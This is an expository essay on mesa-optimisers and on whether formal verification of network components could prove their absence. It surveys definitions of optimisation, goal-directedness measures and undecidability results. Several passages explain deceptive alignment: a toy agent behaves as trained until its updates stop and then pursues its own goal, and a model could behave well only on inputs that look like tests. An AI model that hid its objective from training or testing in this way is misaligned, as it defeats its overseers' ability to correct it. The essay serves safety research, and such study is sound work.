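# Mesa-optimisers and the formal verification of neural network components

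## What a mesa-optimiser is, and what it would mean to rule one out

A mesa-optimiser is a trained machine-learning model that itself searches for ways to reach some objective. People worry about mesa-optimisers mostly because that objective may differ from the one the developers trained the model on. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a neural network, has a precisely stated property on every input in a given set. If engineers could prove enough about the pieces of a network, perhaps they could show that the whole network contains no mesa-optimiser, without having to trust how it behaves in tests.

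### How training can produce a searcher

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose a score, such as the share of images that the network labels correctly, and a procedure such as gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve that score on the training data. Training is therefore a search through possible networks. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what follows if the network found by this search also performs a search itself.

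"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent qualifies, and so does a planning program that compares possible plans. A bottle cap holds water in very reliably but does not qualify, because a human designer did the searching that produced its shape. Most image classifiers are closer to the bottle cap. On this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm running inside it rather than the pattern of its outputs, which is a problem for verification tools that prove properties of outputs.

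In the paper's vocabulary, the base optimiser is the training process, and the base objective is whatever that process rewards. If training produces a model that runs its own search, the model is a mesa-optimiser (the paper offers "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the thing it searches for is the mesa-objective. Programmers specify only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that scored well. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who pursue food, company and comfort, and who sometimes decide against having children. They caution readers against relying too much on the analogy.

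### Objectives that agree only in training

Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers wanted. A model is pseudo-aligned if its mesa-objective matches the base objective on the training data but differs elsewhere.

The paper's toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. On the training mazes, this is indistinguishable from an objective that gives 1 for reaching something red. In a new maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, the agent may walk to a blue door, or it may walk just as competently to a red object. If it walks to a red object, its navigation skill has carried over to the new maze without the intended goal.

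More training data would distinguish an objective about doors from one about redness, but some pairs of objectives are harder to tell apart. Suppose that pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else lights the lamp, and that training rewards only the light. A model that maximises button presses and a model that maximises lamp light will do the same thing. A model can also behave well because of a false belief. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. The robot wrongly believes that dirt vanishes when swept up, so it cleans well until that belief is corrected.

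The case that has drawn the most concern is deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned mesa-optimiser behaves well in training because doing so serves its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to visit corner B as often as possible. The agent runs five times, and its parameters can be updated only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. It can reach B three times by going to A on the first two runs, because training then leaves its objective unchanged. An agent that can work this out will go to A until training ends and then go to B.

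"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists three conditions for deceptive alignment. The mesa-objective must extend across parameter updates. The model must represent that it is being selected for a base objective and have some idea of what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to go away eventually. The paper distinguishes whether a training run could meet all three conditions from whether a real one would.

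### Why training might favour a learned optimiser

For tic-tac-toe, a short list of rules gives perfect play, so training has no reason to produce a searcher. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the balance shifts as tasks become more varied. They put the argument as a small model. An environment has $N$ different instances, each needing its own strategy. The base optimiser has a total budget $P$ of optimisation power, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Some of it, $f(x)$, goes into building a model that can apply $x$ bits of search of its own at run time. The rest goes into tuning the model in advance and has to stretch over all $N$ instances, whereas the model can turn its own search entirely on the instance in front of it. The best amount of learned search is then

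$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right).$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not. If, for illustration, building the search uses $f(x) = x^2$ of the budget, the optimum is $x = N/2$ as long as the budget is large enough, so doubling the variety of the environment doubles the amount of search worth learning.

Training might also produce a mesa-optimiser because a search routine can be simpler to describe than the solutions it finds. Listing every turn through one long maze takes a long description, while a general path-finding routine takes a short one. A training process biased towards simple solutions might therefore produce a routine that solves any maze, even if training included only one. Other pressures make mesa-optimisers less likely. A penalty on computing time, for example, should favour models that do less work when they run and leave more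 of it to training. A model that only stores a separate answer for every input cannot be a mesa-optimiser.

The 2019 analysis focused mostly on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, but the argument does not depend on that setting. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends it to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that learns to predict the next word.

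*Risks from Learned Optimization* presents this argument without experiments and calls it speculative. It describes its formula as a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers as very poorly understood. It predicts mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Researchers have since found learned planners inside some trained networks, so the possibility is no longer hypothetical, but these findings do not confirm the paper's account of why training would favour a planner.

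When Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted the analysis on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, one commenter doubted that hard tasks need search. The commenter argued that a network with enough capacity and training could play chess well using a very large set of learned rules of thumb. Another commenter replied with a game in which two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and a hash function scrambles the string after each move. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides the winner. No rule of thumb seems to help, and the only way to play well is to try out continuations. The first commenter conceded the point and narrowed the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of them.

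The same sceptic raised another objection, which seems to me more damaging to the theory than the one about chess and does not depend on any view about search.

A trained model might have broad capabilities without dividing cleanly into an objective and the machinery that pursues it. People, for example, are often unsure what they want and change their minds about it. If networks turn out like that, "the mesa-objective" may not refer to anything definite for a proof to be about.

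### The whole network can be the optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" to mean a neural network that implements an optimisation process. The phrase "inner optimiser" suggests a separate module or subagent inside the network, but they explicitly reject that reading. Searching a network for such a part and finding none therefore doesn't show that the network isn't a mesa-optimiser.

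Hubinger and colleagues' own discussion does not always fit this picture. They suggest that a model which learns to reason about people, who often act as optimisers, could reuse the same machinery to optimise on its own account. A commenter on their post pointed out that such a model would use its search machinery both to predict what others will do and to plan towards some objective. The model would then contain an optimiser and control how it is used, which is different from being an optimiser. A co-author replied that they meant any case in which the learned algorithm performs optimisation internally. The commenter fairly answered that this did not address the difference between containing an optimiser and being one.

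The distinction matters for verification because a verifier can focus on one region only if the search machinery sits there, rather than being spread across the network. Even then, locating the machinery would not show whether the network uses it to predict other people's plans or to make its own.

### What formal verification proves

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces program proofs back to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved that a small program always computes the factorial of its input. Turing broke the program into single instructions, proved a lemma about each, and combined the lemmas. Proofs about neural networks still follow this pattern. Turing could check his program against a mathematical definition of the factorial, but nobody has such a definition for recognising a cat, so verifiers prove narrower properties. For example, they prove that small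 changes to an image never change its label, or that a collision-avoidance network always turns the aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left.

Such a statement is a specification. In the notation of Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the network is a function $f$, the admissible inputs form a set $\mathcal{X}$, and the verifier must decide whether

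$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}, \quad \psi(f(x)),$$

where $\psi$ is the required property of the output. An input in $\mathcal{X}$ that violates $\psi$ is a counterexample, and a single one refutes the claim.

One of Albarghouthi's miniature networks computes $f(x) = \max(0, 2x+1)$. Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 3 for any input between −1 and 1. On that range, $2x+1$ lies between −1 and 3, so the output lies between 0 and 3, which proves the specification for all of the infinitely many inputs. If the limit is 2 instead, tests at −1, 0 and 0.5 pass with outputs of 0, 1 and 2, but the specification is false because an input of 0.9 gives 2.8. Testing checks only the inputs that somebody thought to try, which is a particular weakness against a deceptively aligned model, because such a model would behave well on exactly the inputs that look like tests.

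A verifier is sound if the property really holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. Completeness, as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines it, also requires that the verifier never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that is not there. Many fast methods give up completeness. Vorobyov and Ilyushin show why with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. A first layer computes their sum and their difference, and a second layer adds those results to get $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only the range of each intermediate value ignores that the sum and difference depend on the same inputs, so it computes a range of −4 to 4. It therefore has to answer "unknown" when asked to prove that the result stays below 3, although the claim is true.

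The computation needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest network in the field's 2025 competition had 138 million parameters. However, the benchmark for vision transformers, which are image models built on the same architecture as language models, used networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The organisers awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. The large penalty was reasonable because verifiers can have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) notes that when one tool claims a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the claim is sound.

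### From proofs about parts to a claim about the whole

A component here is any part of a network that someone verifies on its own. The smallest is a neuron, which combines its inputs into one number. A layer is a row of neurons, and a block is several layers. A convolution kernel is a small operation that the network applies to every patch of an image. An attention head is the unit that a transformer uses to move information between positions in a text. A circuit is a set of connected neurons or heads that together carry out an identifiable computation. These differ a good deal as targets for proof. A layer has obvious boundaries, but researchers have to discover a circuit and then argue about where it ends.

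Current practice often does the opposite and joins parts together before verifying them. One benchmark in the 2025 competition chains an image generator to a second network that evaluates the image, and the verifier treats the pair as one function. Another benchmark began as a tree of small networks with a switch between them. Because verification tools handled the switch badly, its designers trained one larger network to replace the tree.

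To rule out a mesa-optimiser from proofs about components, somebody would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. Each component has a certain property, proved for every input that the component can receive.
2. If all the components have their properties, the network as a whole has some corresponding property.
3. No network with that overall property runs a search for an objective of its own.
4. Therefore this network is not a mesa-optimiser with an objective of its own.

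Verifiers can already prove useful properties of small components, and Turing's method of combining lemmas is a reasonable model for extending those proofs to the whole network. There is no similar precedent for going from a property of the whole network to a proof that it performs no search. That step needs a mathematical definition of an optimiser, and researchers have not agreed on one.

The conclusion to be proved can also vary. One option is to prove that the network contains no optimiser, which is a claim about its algorithm. This would rule out many harmless systems, such as route planners, and may still be too weak, because a system might pursue a coherent objective without search. Hubinger and colleagues concede that they do not know whether this is possible. Another option is to prove that the network contains no misaligned optimiser, which allows search but requires the mesa-objective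 to match the base objective. That proof would require finding the objective in the network and comparing it with the base objective well beyond the training data. The example of the button and the lamp shows how little behaviour may reveal about which objective the network has.

"No inner optimiser can cause this specified harm" is a different kind of claim. It means that, for every input in a stated set, the network's output stays out of a forbidden region, whether or not the network is an optimiser. Verifiers already accept claims in this form, and some alignment research has aimed at something close to it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* starts from the danger that a model performs well in training but behaves unacceptably on some input in deployment. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the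 hope of using a deep understanding of a network to verify that it will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. A proof of this kind would cover only the harms that someone had specified, but it would hold even for a deceptively aligned model, provided that the stated set included the inputs on which the model would defect.

The maze agents show how much these claims differ. An agent that finds doors by searching for a path is an aligned optimiser, and an agent that searches for red things is a misaligned one. A verifier might still prove that neither ever steps on a square marked as dangerous in any maze up to a given size. A lookup table, which does no search and so is not an optimiser, might fail the same specification.

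## Definitions of an optimiser, and whether a verifier could use them

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues wrote that it would be desirable to verify whether a trained network was running a dangerous optimisation process, but that nobody could do so because optimisation had no formal specification. The lack of a specification was a bigger problem than the tools, since one kind of solver could already check, in principle, any precise statement about a network's activations, which are the numbers its neurons compute on the way to an output.

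Seven years later, the situation is roughly the same. The research group Dovetail writes in its undated page *Defining optimization* that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and that people tend to feel they know one when they see it. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, still treats precise definitions of an AI system's goals and beliefs as work to be done. Many definitions of an optimiser have been proposed, though, and some include formulas.

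Under the 2019 definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its algorithm. This is an internal property, so two systems with identical outputs can differ in it. Most rival definitions describe input-output properties, which depend only on which outputs follow from which inputs.

### Three programs on a small grid

Take a grid of 16 squares, with columns a to d and rows 1 to 4. An agent has to reach the bottom right corner, d1. A single wall stands between c2 and d2. Any of three programs can steer the agent:

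- The lookup table stores one move for each square and returns it.
- The search program receives a map of the walls as well as the agent's position. It runs a breadth-first search, listing the squares one step away, then two steps away, and so on until it reaches d1. It then returns the first move of a shortest route.
- The distance program stores, for each square, the number of steps to d1 on the original map. It compares the neighbouring squares that the agent can currently reach and picks the one with the lowest number.

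If all three programs break ties between equally good moves by moving down, they return the same move on all 16 squares. Any statement about their outputs on those squares is then true of all three or of none, so proving it cannot show which program is running. For example, a verifier could prove that the agent always reaches d1 within six moves, but this would be true of both the lookup table and the search program.

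If the wall is moved to between c1 and d1, the search program takes an agent at c1 up to c2, across to d2 and down to the goal. The lookup table keeps returning "right", so the agent pushes against the wall forever. The distance program moves the agent from c1 to a neighbouring square and then, following its stored numbers, straight back to c1.

Adding more maps does not let the verifier rule out a table, because for every finite set of inputs, some table agrees with the search program on all of them. One wall could stand in any of 24 places between neighbouring squares, which gives 24 × 16 = 384 cases. The search program differs from the old table on those, but a larger table with 384 entries matches it. If any combination of walls is allowed, there are $2^{24}$ maps and about 268 million cases, and a table with an entry for each case also matches the search program.

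### Search as a property of the algorithm

Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an internal search for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective, gives the right answer for the lookup table and the search program. One might try to write it as a formula. For an input $x$, a set of options $Y(x)$ and a score $s$, the system returns

$$f(x) = \arg\max_{y \in Y(x)} s(x, y).$$

On its own, this formula excludes nothing, because any function $f$ maximises the $s$ that is 1 when $y = f(x)$ and 0 otherwise. Dovetail lists a version of this problem among its difficult cases, noting that someone can always claim a system was optimising for exactly what it ended up doing. The definition can therefore exclude systems only through the words "internally" and "explicitly represented", neither of which has a mathematical meaning yet.

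A loose reading of the definition includes too many systems. An image classifier scores every label and returns the highest-scoring one, so it compares options by score, but Hubinger and colleagues meant to exclude most classifiers. The distance program is harder to judge. It compares up to four options against a stored objective, much as the definition requires, but everything it has learned fits in 16 numbers and stops working when a wall moves. A stricter rule could require the system to look several steps ahead. That would exclude the distance program, but also a chess program that looks one move ahead and judges positions extremely well.

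To use this definition, a verifier would need a mapping from the network's activations to options and scores. It would then have to prove that, for every input, the mapped activations compare the options by score and the output follows from the best one. This property is precise and internal to the network, and proving it would show that the network contains one particular search.

Proving that no optimiser is present is much harder, because the verifier would have to show that no translation works. If there is no limit on how complicated a translation can be, one will always work, since a complicated enough translation can run the search itself and attach the results to the network's activations. A proof of absence therefore needs an agreed limit on the complexity of translations, which the 2019 definition does not provide.

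### Optimisation as a tendency of a whole system

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines optimisation in terms of the whole physical system instead of the algorithm. Under this definition, an optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed. Builders shut in a chamber with their materials and a blueprint qualify, because if somebody removes a wall overnight, they put it back the next day. A tree and a ball in a valley also qualify, but a feed-forward network that recognises faces does not.

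One of Flint's examples shows why such claims need proof. A short program finds the square root of two by gradient descent on $(x^2-2)^2$, changing its estimate at each step by 0.001 times the slope. The program can recover if someone overwrites the estimate while it runs. The essay gives the basin of attraction as every number the computer can represent, but the true basin is smaller. From −1 the program settles on $-\sqrt{2}$, and from any estimate above about 22.4, each step overshoots so far that the estimate grows in magnitude without limit. The true basin can be found with ordinary mathematics, and a claim about it can serve as a specification.

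On the grid, all three programs form optimising systems together with the agent and the squares, because the agent still reaches d1 after being moved to any square. They differ in what Flint calls robustness, how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, because only the search program still gets the agent to d1 after the wall moves. As long as the disturbances affect only the environment, the program's outputs and the rules of the grid determine both whether the system is optimising and how robust it is. The definition therefore describes a program's input-output behaviour in its surroundings, and the large lookup table meets it as easily as the search program does.

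The definition also includes more than most people want. Dovetail accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimiser and reserves the word "agent" for the more interesting cases. The bottle cap is still a problem, because capping a bottle sharply reduces the number of places where the water can end up. A more practical difficulty for component verification is that the same network might be part of an optimising system when it steers a robot but not when it labels photographs, so inspecting the network alone could not show whether it is part of one.

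With an accurate model of the environment, a verifier could prove that a system reaches a particular target from every point in a given basin, under every listed disturbance. To rule out optimisation, it would have to prove the opposite for every target that might matter.

Flint's essay also describes a property that depends on the inside of the system. A system is retargetable if a tiny change gives it a different target. Changing one stored value in the search program sends the agent to a4 instead of d1, whereas the lookup table needs 16 new entries. Retargetability may therefore be good evidence of a planner, and checking for it doesn't require moving any walls. But it doesn't define a planner, because a bigger table with a separate set of moves for each goal would also change target when someone changed one number.

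### Scoring behaviour by how well a goal predicts it

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a utility function $\mathcal{U}$, which assigns scores to outcomes, than by assuming that it chooses at random. The formula is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it.

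An agent can pursue a goal with more or less skill, and the measure allows for this. For each average score that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Call the set of these policies $\mathcal{Q}$. The maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$\text{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D} \log\big(k_D \, q(D \mid I_D)\big)\Big].$$

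$D$ runs over the agent's decisions, $I_D$ is the information available at each one, and $k_D$ is the number of options. A random guess gives each option a probability of $1/k_D$, so multiplying by $k_D$ compares the prediction with a random guess.

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right with equal probability, and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction comes from a policy that also runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log-probability of that prediction is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50/50 prediction, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its choices just as well. The paper notes that a change of sign could mark the mouse that runs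 away as negatively goal-directed.

They also tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff. The agent's score fell as they mixed more random moves into its behaviour. The score with respect to the true reward also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still behaved optimally. This is reasonable, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

MEG depends only on a system's input-output behaviour in a particular environment, so the lookup table, the search program and the distance program all have the same score on the original grid. MEG therefore cannot detect a mesa-optimiser in the 2019 sense. It might still detect the behaviour that makes people worry about mesa-optimisers, but there are three obstacles to using it in a proof.

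Before computing MEG, somebody has to choose which outcomes to measure. Measuring a language model against the text it produces reveals little, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the set of utility functions is flexible enough. If the model is directed at an outcome that nobody measured, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and they describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness.

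MEG is also an average over the situations that the agent usually meets, and verifiers are designed to avoid this kind of averaging. A mouse that moves at random except on one day in a thousand, when it runs straight for the cheese, has a MEG of at most about 0.0007, whichever utility function the observer tries. A deceptively aligned model that waits for a rare signal could have an equally low MEG.

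The last obstacle, and the most awkward for ruling out goal-directedness, is that the paper's algorithm gives only a lower bound on MEG when the utility function is unknown. The algorithm searches for a utility function that fits, and it can miss the best one. A lower bound can show that a system is goal-directed, but proving that it is not would require an upper bound over every utility function under consideration.

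### The objection that goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Their counterexamples to MEG include a mouse in a grid with no cheese, a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. Optimal behaviour looks the same as random behaviour in all three, which they take to show that the measure is too permissive.

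These examples weaken MEG less than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for a utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this for the stone, but they are unsure about the black hole because the mouse does make a choice. However, both choices give the same utility, so the only policy in $\mathcal{Q}$ is the random one, and the mouse's MEG is exactly zero. They are still right that a zero can mean either that a system isn't pursuing a goal or that it can't achieve it. They mention a later method by Everitt and others that might help, because it first measures what an agent can do and then how much of that ability it uses.

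Their objection about granularity is stronger. A mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour may fit all three. Adding a condition to any goal defined by a list of conditions produces a different goal, and the same behaviour may fit both. Similarly, the maze agent from the 2019 paper might be looking for doors or for red things. Inner alignment depends on such distinctions, so the objection is central here.

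Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence for a claim about goals in general, because it shows only that some fairly simple classifiers could not distinguish the networks by their weights. The weights determine everything a network does, and someone with samples from the two tasks could probably sort the networks by running them.

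Defenders of these measures can reply that they are useful tools even if their assumptions are imperfect. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are amenable to that view, provided researchers state the assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. This is largely enough for verification, which needs a definition fixed in advance but not one that every observer would share. However, the resulting theorem would cover only the outcomes and utility functions that people had chosen to list. It could show that a network pursues none of the listed goals to a specified degree, which is meaningful but much weaker than showing that the network has no goals of its own.

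### A metric that claims to detect mesa-optimisers

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, addresses mesa-optimisers directly. The starting point is active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an organism reduces surprise either by changing its model of the world or by changing the world. Kapelko's ideal agent minimises

$$A = \alpha L_{\text{Curiosity}} + \beta L_{\text{Empowerment}} + \gamma L_{\text{Mesa}}.$$

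Curiosity concerns errors in the agent's predictions. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's next $n$ actions can carry about its later state, and is high when the agent has many options with predictable results. Kapelko judges another system by finding a reward function that would explain the system's behaviour, converting it to a standard form, and measuring its distance from the ideal agent's reward function. The STARC conversion removes differences that have no effect on behaviour. A system counts as a mesa-optimiser if the distance is small.

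Under this formula, an agent that minimises $A$ with a positive $\beta$ would reduce its own empowerment, the opposite of what was intended. The definition also looks circular, because the ideal agent meant to identify mesa-optimisers already contains a term for them. Kapelko concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

Even if someone fixed these problems, the metric would still compare reward functions inferred from behaviour. It would therefore depend only on inputs and outputs, and could not distinguish the lookup table from the search program. It would probably also fail to identify the search program as an optimiser. A route planner that heads for one corner does not try to explore or keep its options open, so it is far from Kapelko's ideal, although it is clearly an optimiser by the 2019 definition.

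A verifier would also need to know which reward function to attribute to the network, because this metric takes one as an input. Levine points out that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. Inferring a network's goal is a large enough problem to need its own treatment.

### Whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internals

These behavioural definitions would be much more useful if a system's behaviour revealed its internal structure. The agent structure problem is the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also contain representations of the world and of a goal, and a process that uses both to choose actions.

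Without further conditions the answer is no, as the table with 268 million entries shows. The problem is more interesting when the system's size is limited. Storing one of four moves takes two bits, so that table needs over 500 million bits, while a network with 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 320,000. If such a network made the right move in every case, it could not be storing the moves one by one. It might be searching, calculating distances outward from the goal, or exploiting some regularity that nobody has noticed. Proving that small size forces search would mean ruling out the last possibility, which would require the definition of search that is still missing.

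Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something in this direction. They consider an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, which the agent can observe completely. $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence. It has to succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent, with a shortfall of at most a fraction $\delta$. From this agent's choices alone, an algorithm can recover estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ that satisfy

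$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The algorithm offers the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a robot will push a stiff door 100 times and can aim for it to open either at most 40 times or more than 40 times. A competent robot commits to the likelier goal. An observer can estimate how often the door opens by varying the threshold of 40 and seeing where the robot's choice changes. For an event that happens half the time, with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075 when $n = 101$ and about 0.0075 when $n = 10{,}001$.

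Richens and colleagues also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. A second theorem shows that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal.

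So broad competence over long sequences of goals implies that a policy encodes an accurate model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result beyond fully observed environments. The result constrains what such agents can be like but leaves the agent structure problem open. The theorem concerns the policy, so a vast table of states, goals and progress so far would yield the same model as a planner with the same policy. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. Levine makes the same point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and allows that even a policy may contain one implicitly.

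The theorem's contrapositive may be more useful to a verifier. If the model recovered from a policy is less accurate than the bound requires, the agent cannot have the stated level of competence in that environment. This would prove a limit on what the system can do, as a claim about specified harms requires, although testing the agent on the same goals might show that limit more directly.

### What the undecidability results rule out

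Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is inner aligned. Their argument rests on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Let $\varphi_x$ be the function computed by program $x$ in a numbered list of all possible programs, which is undefined on any input where the program runs forever. Let $P$ be any set that contains some but not all of these functions. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every $x$, whether $\varphi_x$ belongs to $P$.

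Melo and colleagues first give an informal argument. Suppose a judge function approves or rejects each output for a given input, and a verifier reports whether the judge would approve all of a model's outputs. Someone could then write a model that runs the verifier on its own code and makes the verdict false. If the verdict is "aligned", the model produces an output that the judge rejects. If it is "misaligned", the model produces only outputs that the judge approves.

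The formal version uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Given any program $M$ and input $i$, we can build a new model that first runs $M$ on $i$ and then, if that finishes, behaves acceptably on every input. The new model is aligned exactly when $M$ halts on $i$. A general verifier for alignment would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

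The proof is sound, but it covers less than the phrase "inner alignment" suggests. Melo and colleagues call a model inner aligned if a judge approves all its outputs. This is close to the claim that no inner optimiser can cause a specified harm. It doesn't address whether the model contains an optimiser or what such an optimiser is searching for. Those are internal properties, which Rice's theorem does not cover. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes the same limit and gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. But properties outside the theorem can still be undecidable. For example, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a particular line of its own code, and a search routine might begin on that line.

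More importantly, both arguments concern arbitrary programs that may run forever, whereas a trained feed-forward network performs a fixed number of operations and stops. If its input has $L$ bits, a verifier could in principle try all $2^L$ possible inputs, as Melo and colleagues themselves point out. The grid needs 16 checks. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits per pixel has 6,272 bits, so trying every input is infeasible. The practical question is then how much computation a cleverer method can save, which undecidability results don't address.

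The same reasoning applies to internal properties. A fixed network produces a finite record of activations for each input. If researchers agreed on a definition of search that a program could check against these records, whether the network ever searches would also be decidable. The obstacles to proving that a fixed network contains no mesa-optimiser are the lack of such a definition and the amount of computation required.

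A language model that keeps acting on its own earlier outputs may never stop. Melo and colleagues show that this can happen even when the model is guaranteed to finish each step. They recommend building in a limit, such as a counter that forces the agent to stop after a certain number of steps. A real computer's finite memory already limits the number of possible states, but a million bits allow $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ of them, so they recommend limits that leave a manageable number to check.

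Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting attention to finite systems doesn't remove the difficulty. The safety of one fixed finite system is decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, so computer scientists expect no efficient method for solving it. A claim about all finite systems is undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita thinks this larger claim is the relevant one because an advanced AI might keep rewriting itself, and nobody could certify in advance everything it might become.

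This is a fair warning about systems that modify themselves without limit, but it applies less to a developer who wants to verify one network with frozen weights. Even if a system proposed changes to itself, the developer could require each new version to remain a finite network and pass verification before it runs. The theorem allows this because each check concerns one fixed system. Each check could still take a lot of computation.

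The impossibility results also assume that somebody else picks the program. Developers choose what they build, so they can restrict themselves to systems they know how to verify. Melo and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend starting from a finite set of models and operations with proven properties, and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties.

They show how this works for halting. If every layer halts, so does a finite stack of layers. They also describe a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces anything it rejects with a safe default. The filter works on any model that halts, if someone can write the judge, and it guarantees acceptable outputs whatever the model computes internally. Neither example shows that joining two aligned networks produces another aligned network.

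## How proofs about parts combine into a proof about the whole

Proofs about the parts of a network can be combined if each part guarantees what the proof about the next part assumes. The parts do not all need to have the same property. This method is mathematically sound for input-output properties, and researchers have built it into working tools. The tools rely on ordinary verifiers, which analyse one network at a time.

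### How a verifier analyses one network

Take a network with one input, $x$, between −1 and 1, and two neurons whose outputs it adds together:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Both neurons use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the specification is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. A verifier takes the three equations, the condition $-1 \le x \le 1$, and the negation of the specification, $y > 1.5$, and looks for values that satisfy all of them at once. Any such values are a counterexample. If the verifier shows that none exist, it has proved the specification. Verification papers report this result as "unsat", short for "unsatisfiable".

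To show that no such values exist, the verifier bounds what each layer can output. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, both neurons output something between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't settle the question, because 2 is more than 1.5. The bound is too high because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once, although $h_1$ does so only at $x = 1$ and $h_2$ only at $x = -1$.

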